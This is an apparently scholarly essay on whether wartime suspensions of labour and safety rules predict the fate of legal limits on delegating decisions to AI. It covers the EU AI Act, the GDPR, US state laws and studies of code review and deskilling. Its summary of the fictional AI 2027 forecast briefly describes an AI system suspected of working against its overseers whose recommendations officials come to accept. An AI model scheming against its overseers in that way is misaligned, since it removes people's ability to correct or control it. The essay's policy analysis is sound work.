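Higgs wrote about governments gaining power. A government that suspends a limit on factory hours or AI delegation gives up some control over private firms, so his theory does not directly predict that the suspension will last. If anything, O'Reilly and Powell's result suggests the opposite, since the countries they studied came out of their wars with more regulation on average. Those countries could still have lost particular rules, and O'Reilly and Powell also cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that wars can break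 up interest groups and clear the way for deregulation.

Parts of Higgs's explanation do apply to suspended rules. A firm that profits from an exemption will defend it as an agency defends its budget, and the public may get used to a missing protection as easily as to a new tax. Officials who grant exemptions also gain power, even though the firms face fewer rules. British ministers were still using that kind of power under Regulation 59 in the 1950s.

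In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) doubt that ratchets explain much. They were writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when others feared a permanent loss of civil liberties. Ackerman (2004), for instance, warned that four or five attacks on that scale could set off a cycle of repressive laws that would devastate civil liberties by 2050. Posner and Vermeule ask what would stop a later government from reversing an emergency measure it no longer needed. They also question whether people's preferences adapt as the theory requires, and whether a lasting change would necessarily be bad.

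In their reply to a critic, Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule argue that a measure may last because the emergency taught people something. The September 11 attacks showed that hijackers might be willing to die, so stricter airport security made sense long afterwards. But an emergency can also remove political obstacles to something officials already wanted. A suspension that lasts for that reason is much closer to the ratchet that critics fear.

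Both sides accept that emergencies shift power. Vermeule (2008) says that executives usually receive more authority, and that the question is whether they receive more than rational legislators would give them. Three recent suspensions show why the answer can vary by case.

### Truck drivers, 2020 to 2023

American truck drivers may normally drive at most eleven hours in a shift. On 13 March 2020 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which sets the limit, lifted it nationwide for drivers carrying supplies needed in the pandemic. The list of eligible loads changed several times and at various points included medical supplies, groceries, livestock and fuel. The agency repeatedly extended the suspension, then let it expire on 15 October 2022.

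The agency then narrowed this relief. Under its old rule, when a state governor declared an emergency, drivers helping with the response were automatically exempt from nearly all federal safety rules for up to thirty days. A rule issued in October 2023 and in force since that December cut the exemption to fourteen days and limited it to the rules on driving hours. The exemption after a presidential declaration is still broad and still lasts thirty days. Under the new rule, ordinary market problems, such as inflation or a shortage of drivers, do not count as an emergency unless they immediately threaten human life.

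Higgs's theory predicts pressure to keep the relief, and two and a half years of extensions are consistent with that. But the suspension ended, and the agency responded by narrowing its own emergency power. Posner and Vermeule's account fits better, because officials seem to have learned that the old exemption was too broad. The agency did permanently loosen some rules on breaks in 2020, but it had proposed those changes in August 2019, before the pandemic.

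### Remote prescribing since 2020

A 2008 law generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs, such as stimulants and some opioids, over the internet. The law makes an exception for a public health emergency, so from early 2020 doctors could prescribe these drugs after a video call, or in some cases a phone call.

The emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but the exception has in effect continued. The Drug Enforcement Administration had proposed restoring much of the in-person requirement, and received more than 38,000 comments. It then issued a temporary rule that extended the pandemic arrangements while it reconsidered. Three more temporary rules followed, the latest of which runs until 31 December 2026. In January 2025 the agency also proposed a permanent system of special registrations for doctors who prescribe remotely.

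Both theories explain part of this. Telehealth companies and their patients had become a constituency for the waiver, as Higgs would expect. But the waiver had also shown that many people could get treatment for addiction or attention disorders without travelling to a clinic, and Posner and Vermeule consider such new information a good reason to keep a policy. Neither theory explains why the policy has continued through repeated temporary extensions. If remote prescribing is safe enough to continue for more than six years, the government could have written a permanent rule, and if it is not, repeated extensions are a poor way to manage the danger.

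Of the three cases, this one is closest to a limit on AI delegation. The suspended rule requires a professional to do something slow and expensive before a decision takes effect, and the service worked well enough without it that people came to depend on its suspension. If the rule returned, a patient whose only psychiatrist is five hundred miles away would immediately lose treatment, at least for a while.

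### Ukraine's labour law since 2022

Ukraine's parliament passed a wartime labour law on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. It raised the maximum working week from 40 hours to 60 and let employers suspend parts of their agreements with unions. In July parliament limited the 60-hour week to critical infrastructure, such as defence and essential services. Most of the law expires when martial law ends. Parliament must approve each extension of martial law, usually for ninety days, and has done so repeatedly.

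Two other laws in the summer of 2022 went further. One let firms with up to 250 employees set many working conditions, including grounds for dismissal, in individual contracts instead of following the labour code. It too applies only under martial law. The other created contracts with no fixed hours. Employers may use these for up to a tenth of their staff and must pay for at least 32 hours a month. This second law has no expiry clause.

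Both bills dated from early 2021, a year before the invasion, and unions had opposed them. Ukraine's martial law bans strikes and mass gatherings, so the unions could do much less to stop them in 2022. The emergency seems to have removed a political obstacle rather than provided new evidence for the bills. The government could argue that firms that were relocating or under bombardment needed flexible contracts, and many probably did, but that argument only supports a law that lasts as long as the war.

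The wartime law's link to martial law is also a weaker check than it appears. The ninety-day extension vote decides whether the country stays on a war footing. A deputy who thinks the labour rules have gone too far can't reasonably vote to end martial law over them, so the vote provides almost no review of the labour suspension itself.

### Clauses that force a decision

Expiry clauses differ mainly in who has to act to keep a suspension going, and how hard that is. The table compares five.

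| Measure | When it lapses | What keeps it in force |
|---|---|---|
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 16 | After six months | Notice to affected workers and a chance for a hearing |
| US truck drivers' relief after a governor's declaration, since December 2023 | After 14 days | An extension by the federal agency |
| US remote prescribing | On a date set in a temporary rule | Another temporary rule |
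| Ukraine's labour law of March 2022 | When martial law ends | A vote of parliament to prolong martial law |
| US National Emergencies Act | After one year | A notice from the President |

Section 16 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Secretary of Labor exempt employers from workplace safety rules where this is necessary "to avoid serious impairment of the national defense". The Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An exemption can last more than six months only if affected employees have been notified and given a chance to be heard. This gives a say to the people who know whether the danger is real and whether the exemption is still needed. But the Secretary still decides, and workers at an arms factory may be reluctant to speak against their employer in wartime.

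Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to stop emergencies from lasting for decades. A declared emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it, and both houses of Congress are supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. But Presidents routinely renew most emergencies, and Congress has largely ignored the six-month reviews. Annual renewals kept the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 in force for more than four decades.

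A 1983 Supreme Court decision weakened the Act further. The Act had originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but the Court ruled against such legislative vetoes, so a resolution ending an emergency had to go to the President, who could veto it. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with President Biden's signature, but his administration had already planned to end it a month later.

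Many of these emergencies support economic sanctions that Congress broadly favours, so routine renewal does not always mean neglect. But an annual deadline is a weak limit when the person who benefits from a power can renew it with a brief notice. Continuing an emergency takes the President less effort than explaining why it should end.

### Which suspensions ended

A fixed end date was neither necessary nor sufficient for a suspension to end. Britain brought back shorter hours for women in 1916 without waiting for one, while the emergency permission for remote prescribing has repeatedly outlasted its deadlines. To end its suspension in 1945, New York only had to stop granting dispensations. Britain needed new legislation to restore union customs because they had never been law. That legislation came nine months after the Armistice.

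Restoration was more likely when the suspension hurt someone with power. British unions could strike, had a written promise, and could point to the employers' own records. Ukraine's unions had none of this leverage in 2022. The women dismissed in 1919 had little influence over the terms of restoration, which were correspondingly harsh.

The results of a suspension mattered at least as much. Long hours in munitions works stopped being productive, and by late 2022 the case for letting truckers drive longer had weakened as the pandemic eased. Remote prescribing remained useful after the emergency that had justified it. These are only a few cases, and a government that can choose when to end a suspension will tend to end the ones it no longer wants. But the cases suggest that the hardest suspension to reverse is one that works well for most people and harms a few who cannot organise.

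## Emergency clauses in today's AI rules

A government that went to war in late 2026 would have few limits on AI delegation to suspend. The best-known American laws on powerful AI models regulate the companies that develop them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. None of these laws stops a hospital, an insurer or a grid company from handing a decision to AI. The rules that do reserve a role for humans come mainly from the European Union and from state laws on health insurance.

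### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that these include AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity networks. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, reverse its output and stop it safely.

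This is weaker than a rule that a human must approve each decision. An AI system could cut power to a district by itself and still comply, if an engineer was watching and could stop it. The oversight need only be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a company and its supplier can argue about how close it should be.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains one firm limit on delegation. When AI identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems for policing, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception does not require an emergency and has no end date, and it covers many of the authorities most likely to use the technology.

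Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity networks, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers said that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The biggest delay to human oversight of AI in Europe so far therefore came through ordinary peacetime legislation.

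Some systems may stay exempt for much longer. A supplier that sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private grid company could in principle keep an old system indefinitely, but AI software changes so often that few systems are likely to remain exempt for many years.

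### The military exclusion

Article 2 of the AI Act permanently exempts military, defence and national security systems, and the exemption covers private firms as well as armies. Like Britain's 1915 regulation, it depends on the purpose of the work, but it applies only when the work has no other purpose.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, the Act covers a military system that someone uses for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. A civilian system put to military use falls outside the Act. The same software could therefore be exempt when it protects an air base's power supply and regulated when it runs the public grid.

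A government might argue that in wartime the public grid is a matter of national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) describes case law that partly supports and partly weakens this argument. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice defined national security to include "protecting the essential functions of the State", which an attack that blacked out a country would surely threaten. But the same ruling limited the national security exception to activities that governments carry out alone. Once a state imposes duties on private firms in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with this ruling because the exclusion extends to private entities. If the Court agreed, a privately owned grid company could not rely on the exclusion.

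The Court also distinguished threats to national security, which are unusually serious and arise from specific circumstances, from risks to public security, which are general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou notes that it is hard to say when one becomes the other. A wave of cyberattacks in the first week of a war would be a strong case for the exclusion, but after four years of daily attacks, a court might think the danger had become permanent and should be handled under ordinary law.

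### What Article 46 lifts

The AI Act's own emergency clause is narrow. A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it into use. Under *Article 46* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, may let a specific system into use before the assessment is complete for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or "key industrial and infrastructural assets".

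In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using an AI system without permission, provided they request permission during or soon after the use. If it is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This works for a list of suspects, but it can't undo a decision that has already been carried out, such as sending the only fire engine to the wrong street.

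The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment proceeds. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If a member state objects, or the Commission has doubts, the Commission decides whether the authorisation stands. These safeguards are better than those Britain attached to its factory exemptions in either war, when no outside body could overrule the Home Secretary.

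Article 46 of the EU AI Act cannot release anyone from human oversight. The authority may grant an authorisation only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's substantive requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. A grid company could therefore install AI sooner, but its engineers must still be able to stop it. The 2026 delay did not affect Article 46, which has applied since August. It currently has little effect because the requirements that the conformity assessment would check are not yet in force.

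### Automated decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains an older limit that already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would usually cover a refusal of credit or medical treatment, but not switching off a substation, because that is not a decision about an individual.

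Even in peacetime the limit has large exceptions. A company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person has explicitly consented to it, but the company must still offer human intervention on request. A national law can authorise other automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

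Article 23 allows a further restriction in emergencies and some other situations. The EU or a member state may pass a law that restricts the right in order to protect national security, defence, public security or other important public interests, including public health. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of people's fundamental rights. The law should also specify, where relevant, its purpose, scope and safeguards against abuse. Article 23 sets no maximum duration, so the legislature decides whether to include an expiry clause.

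Hungary used this kind of power during the pandemic. In May 2020 its government issued a decree suspending the handling of people's requests under Articles 15 to 22 where the data was used to fight the virus. The suspension was to last until the state of emergency ended. In June the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said that an emergency could justify restricting rights, but that suspending them with no clear time limit would amount to a blanket suspension and would be unlawful. Hungary's state of emergency ended about two weeks later. Probably few of the affected requests concerned automated decisions, but the case shows how quickly a government can suspend Article 22 along with other rights, without debating it separately.

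Peacetime reform may do more to weaken the limit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 so that a company could automate a contract decision even if a person could make it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions "could become the default" in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then found that national governments had apparently dropped the change from their compromise text. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards such as human review on request, but keeps tighter rules for sensitive data.

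### What a governor could suspend

California's SB 1120, which allows only licensed professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary, has no emergency clause, but the governor could still suspend it. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can suspend "any regulatory statute" during a state of emergency after determining that strict compliance would hinder the response. A war overseas would not qualify as an emergency by itself, but the Act's definition includes epidemics, cyberterrorism and sudden energy shortages. A separate "state of war emergency" begins automatically if an enemy attacks the United States.

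If the army had called up thousands of doctors, a governor could plausibly find that reviewing insurance claims was a poor use of the remaining doctors' time. The suspension could last as long as the emergency, and California's Covid-19 emergency lasted almost three years. The legislature can end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, which the governor cannot veto.

SB 1120 leaves insurers an easier option than a suspension, though, because it does not stop software from approving care. An insurer that ran short of doctors could let AI approve straightforward requests and leave only the doubtful ones for a human, or stop requiring advance approval for some treatments. This would cost money but protect patients better than a suspension would. A governor who suspended the rule anyway would have to explain why a faster response required letting software refuse treatment.

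Texas has a similar limit, but it is less clear that the governor could suspend it. SB 815, passed in 2025, bars automated systems from making, even in part, a decision that care is not medically necessary. In a disaster, the Texas governor may suspend "any regulatory statute prescribing the procedures for conduct of state business". California's statute has the word "or" after "regulatory statute", so its governor can suspend regulatory statutes as well as those prescribing procedures for state business. Read literally, the Texas power covers only rules about how the state conducts its own business, which would exclude SB 815 because it regulates private companies. But Governor Greg Abbott read the power broadly during the pandemic, so an insurer might still get SB 815 suspended.

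| Rule | What it reserves to humans | Who can lift it | Ground | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to override and stop high-risk AI | Nobody under the Act, but some uses fall outside it | Exclusively military, defence or national security use | As long as that use lasts | Courts |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirmation of a biometric match by two people | EU or national law, for police, border, migration and asylum uses | The double check is disproportionate | No limit | Courts |
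| AI Act, Article 46 | Nothing itself; it postpones the conformity assessment | National market surveillance authority | Public security, life and health, the environment, key assets | While the assessment proceeds | Member states can object; the Commission decides |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person, with exceptions | EU or national legislation | Security, defence and other important public interests | No fixed limit | Courts |
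| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | Governor | An emergency in which compliance would hinder the response | Until the emergency ends | Legislature or courts |
| Texas SB 815 | Finding that care is not medically necessary | Possibly the governor | A disaster in which compliance would hinder the response | 30 days, renewable | Legislature or courts |

The rules with the weakest time limits are also the ones that reserve actual decisions for people. Article 46 has the strictest procedure, but it does not change human oversight.

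### The Manchester Compact and other agreements

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has no emergency clause because it has no text yet, only four broad aims set out by the Prime Minister's Office. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to release proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, so Britain is unlikely to decide on an emergency clause at home first.

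The aim closest to a limit on delegation is that AI should do what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Like Article 14, it concerns people's ability to intervene. A grid company could meet this aim without having a person approve each shutdown, so the company might never need a wartime exemption. If negotiators turn the aim into a firmer rule, they will have to decide whether it applies to armed forces and whether a country under attack can suspend it.

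The same announcement shows that an emergency can lead to stricter regulation. The government said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suggested that AI tools had enabled it. In response, it promised to pass a bill that would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not propose relaxing any limits on AI.

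The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI permanently exempts national security. Verfassungsblog notes that this exemption resembles the AI Act's, although countries remain bound by other human rights treaties. A party can also leave the Convention on roughly three months' notice, even during a war. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used to train new models. A hospital or grid company that only used existing AI would not need a release from that cap.

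### Releasing a grid company in wartime

Suppose in 2029 an EU country is at war and cyberattacks are hitting its electricity grid. The grid operator has lost half its engineers to the army and wants AI to cut off damaged areas at night with nobody on duty to supervise it.

The company's lawyers would first check whether Article 14 covers the system. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* summarises draft guidelines that class AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. A system that only warns the control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk, and neither is one that looks for intruders on the communications network without acting on the controls. AI that carries out shutdowns itself would almost certainly be covered, unless the company had installed the same model before December 2027 and its design had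 not changed. The AI Act also requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, so leaving the control room empty would breach the Act.

The company could next apply to its national authority under Article 46. Protecting the grid is one of the listed grounds, but the authority could approve only a system that people could oversee. One engineer might supervise several regions remotely, which would stretch Article 14 without suspending it and might solve the company's problem.

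If it was not, the government could not issue an exemption order as a British Home Secretary did, because EU law overrides conflicting national law. It would need a basis in the EU's treaties, and could rely on Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to set aside the oversight rule for the grid. That article recognises that a member state may have to take special measures in a war, and requires governments to consult each other about the effects on the single market. If the Commission or another member state thought this was an abuse, it could go straight to the Court of Justice, which would hear the case in private. A patient or customer could not use that route, although national courts might still hear a claim.

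The EU could also suspend the rule for everyone. The ordinary legislation that delayed Article 14 took nearly eight months from proposal to signature, even though lawmakers faced a deadline. Article 122 of the same treaty is faster because it lets national ministers adopt emergency economic measures on a proposal from the Commission, without a vote in the European Parliament. It specifically mentions energy supply.

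Ministers used Article 122 in this way after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2022 they adopted a regulation that sped up permits for renewable energy, partly by allowing governments to exempt some projects from environmental assessments. It was meant to last 18 months, but ministers later extended parts of it by a year. A war outside the EU thus led to a temporary suspension of its civilian rules for non-military work. A similar measure could release grid companies from Article 14. It would be much harder to justify for insurers, because their refusals of treatment don't help secure the energy supply.

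The company could act faster, without any new law, by deciding for itself that defending the grid in wartime is exclusively a national security purpose and switching on the unsupervised system that night. The AI Act does not require a security finding, a permit or a notice before someone relies on the military exclusion, whereas a factory owner in 1915 had to apply for an order. The first official record of the company's release from the rules might therefore be a lawsuit after something went wrong. The national authority might disagree with the company's decision, but it would be reluctant to fine a company for keeping the power on during a war.

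The military exclusion would be harder for a hospital to use, because even a hospital full of wounded soldiers usually treats civilians too. If its AI was part of a medical device, Article 46 would require it to use the emergency procedure in medical device law, which can waive the assessment before use where public health requires it. To let software alone decide which patients to treat, the hospital would also have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, probably through a new national law, and any national rule that reserves the decision to a doctor.

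## Whether limits on AI delegation would give way as factory hours did

The grid company and the hospital would each look for a gap in one rule. A government at war could go much further and release most firms from most limits on AI delegation at once. Britain never did this with its Factory Acts, even in 1915, but AI differs from factory labour in ways that could make a general release more likely and harder to undo.

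### The case that release would be general

A bicycle factory had to retool before it could make shell cases, but an AI model needs little conversion to move between civilian and military work. In a January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted the department's three million civilian and military staff to have access to leading models. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, describes plans to run commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

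An insurer could then argue that software good enough to help plan a military campaign is good enough to judge a claim for a knee operation. Hegseth did not propose this argument, which is an inference from the memo. Its obvious weakness is that a limit on delegation applies to a decision rather than a model, so lawmakers can let the army use a model freely and still require a doctor's approval when an insurer uses it.

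Governments at war also stretch the meaning of essential work, as Britain did when it classed soap as "munitions". AI 2027, a fictional but detailed forecast of an AI race between the United States and China, describes a more extreme case. In the bleaker of its two endings, both governments create special economic zones in 2028 to speed up a military build-up. AI plans production there, and "red tape is waived". The factories make some weapons and some consumer goods, but most of their capacity goes into building more capacity. The zones keep spreading even after the two countries agree to stop arming in 2029. A story about superhuman AI is not evidence of what governments would do, but it suggests a plausible way for wartime waivers to widen, because it is hard to say whether a factory that builds other factories is military or civilian.

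Pressure to match a rival's speed already exists. Hegseth wrote in his memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend). He told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He also ordered a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also said "we are blowing up these barriers".

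All of this concerns the armed forces. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that because nations, firms and individuals all compete, stopping them from using a better AI system would take unprecedented coordination. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition in peacetime. War seems likely to strengthen that competition in industries that affect the fighting, though this is less certain for health insurance.

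The most important difference from factory hours is that AI does not get tired. Long weeks in munitions works eventually stopped raising output, which gave the Ministry of Munitions its own reason to bring back the 60-hour limit. A firm that released AI from human approval would see no such effect. In AI 2027, the AI systems "never sleep or rest", while the human researchers burn themselves out working in shifts to keep up. If that is roughly right, the case for leaving AI free of human approval would look stronger the longer the release lasted. This is also an inference, but research from 2026 bears directly on it.

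### The case that it would stay partial

The historical record mostly supports this view. Wartime exemptions usually covered specified matters, came with conditions, and ended. New York is a better precedent for AI than the British munitions works because it ended its dispensations in 1945 without needing proof that long hours had failed.

Wartime governments also tend to want more control over powerful industries. Even in AI 2027, frightened officials take more control of the leading AI company after a leak in October 2027 and put government employees on its oversight committee. But this doesn't give them an effective check on the AI. In the bleaker ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using a system that some researchers suspect of working against them, and by 2028 the authorities "almost always accept" the recommendations of its successor.

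In his memo, Hegseth likewise demanded contracts that allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not restrict the department, while he pushed staff to hand more work to AI. A state's wish for control protects the authority of ministers and generals, but it does little to protect that of a doctor who reviews an insurer's claims. However, a limit on delegation enacted by Congress would survive the memo, because the new board can waive the department's own rules but not statutes.

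Some releases from the limits would also be justified, such as letting a grid company's AI act without an operator's approval during a fast-moving cyberattack. A limit with no lawful exception would probably fail in the first such attack, because the company would break it and few prosecutors would want the case. The Leeds munitions cases of 1915 suggest that courts might be no stricter. Similarly, Ukraine suspended a landmine treaty even though the treaty had no suspension clause.

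People who want a limit to last therefore have a reason to write an exemption procedure into it, even though some firms and officials will abuse the procedure. That reason is much weaker for the rule that only a doctor may refuse treatment on an insurer's behalf, because the rule does fairly little to hinder a war effort. A government could leave it without exemptions and run little risk that anyone would abandon it outright.

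### Would release correct itself?

One of the best tests so far comes from a software company in peacetime. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed code changes within a year. A colleague usually reviewed a change before it went into the product. The study describes no legal duty to keep that review, so it tests what happens to human approval when the production target is strong and the rule requiring approval is weak.

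The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90 per cent of changes to AI. Total changes had risen to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
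| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Because the total had tripled, these shares imply that the number of changes no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers together commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but they could not keep up. The company coped mainly by letting changes bypass them.

Munitions managers could eventually see the harm from long hours in their output figures. This company's managers had no such warning. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and follow-up fixes did not noticeably increase. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code, and that the company may have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-written. Their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but leaves slow damage possible. Human review may have been catching little,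 in which case dropping some of it was reasonable, or it may have been catching problems that take years to appear. A government that suspended a limit on delegation could easily face the same uncertainty, with much more at stake.

The gains from AI may also be smaller than they look. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that the benefit shrank as work moved towards a finished product. Together, AI tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

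Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of one stage of their model, with equal weights chosen only for illustration, is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

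Here X is what the AI produces, H is human effort, Y is finished work, and all three start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's output raises finished work to only 1.21, and no further increase in the AI's output can raise it above 1.26. Other weights would change that limit, but there would still be one.

The ceiling exists because people are still part of the process, and a minister who wanted more output might decide to take them out. A skeptic could instead conclude that lifting limits on AI would gain little. These figures could therefore help people who want to remove a limit, unlike the measurements made in 1916, which helped people who wanted to restore one. Whether removing the limit would raise output depends on how much checking the AI's work needs. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen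 if AI writes code that needs less review, and they warn that their estimates may not apply to other industries.

A ministry could also reach the wrong conclusion by counting the wrong thing. If it had judged the coding tools by commits, it would have reported a near-tripling, even though there was no measured increase in people's use of new apps. The number of decisions an AI system makes per hour is closer to a count of commits than to a measure of use.

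A lifted limit is most likely to be restored where mistakes show quickly and hurt someone with the power to reimpose it. A grid company that wrongly cuts power to a district finds out within minutes, and so does the government. The munitions works were similar, because lost output hurt the ministry that wanted the shells. By contrast, an insurer whose software wrongly refuses treatment saves money at first. The patient bears the harm and may never learn that a doctor would have decided differently, so there is little reason to expect the insurer to ask for the old limit back.

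### Could people take the decisions back?

A firm can comply with a restored limit on delegation only if it still has people able to make the decisions.

Much of the debate about lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres adopted it with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

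A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For less experienced doctors the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. The rise from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

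The Norwegian trial is closer to what would happen if a government restored a limit, because its doctors had to give up AI, whereas AI had become routine at the Polish centres by the time of the later examinations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also lists several published objections to the Polish study. The patients in the earlier and later examinations differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

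One weakness of Pedersen and colleagues' trial is that AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, the estimate for experienced doctors was precise enough to be useful. The plausible range for their odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, where a ratio below 1 would mean they had become less likely to find a polyp. The Polish study's ratio was 0.69, although it counted adenomas rather than larger polyps. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a further colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, also described that study's results as reassuring.

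Experiments outside medicine disagree too. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave some participants AI help with twelve problems and then took it away for three more. Those participants solved fewer of the last three, and gave up more often, than people who had never had help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) assigned AI at random and found no later harm, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. All three measured short-term effects, so they are a poor guide to a war that lasts three years.

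On this evidence, experienced staff would probably keep most of their skill through a suspension of a few months. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats lost skill as in principle the easiest kind of damage to repair, because the person can start practising again. People who join during the suspension are a bigger concern. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", in which AI does the work through which someone would have learned it. A junior doctor who joins an insurer in the first year of a war and never judges a claim alone has no such skill to recover, and the number of doctors in this position grows with each year of suspension.

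Some of the older staff may also have gone for good, depending on why they left. An engineer called up by the army may well want the old job back when the war ends, but one dismissed because AI could do the work has probably found another job, and the company has little reason to rehire. Any estimate of how many would return is a guess, and the claim that a long release could not be undone depends heavily on that number.

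Restoring a limit can be difficult even if nobody leaves, because the amount of work grows. To comment on 39 per cent of changes again at the volume of April 2026, reviewers at the software company would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did. Likewise, an insurer that tripled its business during a suspension would need more doctors than it had before the war, or have to slow down.

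### Safeguards, and what they would cost in a war

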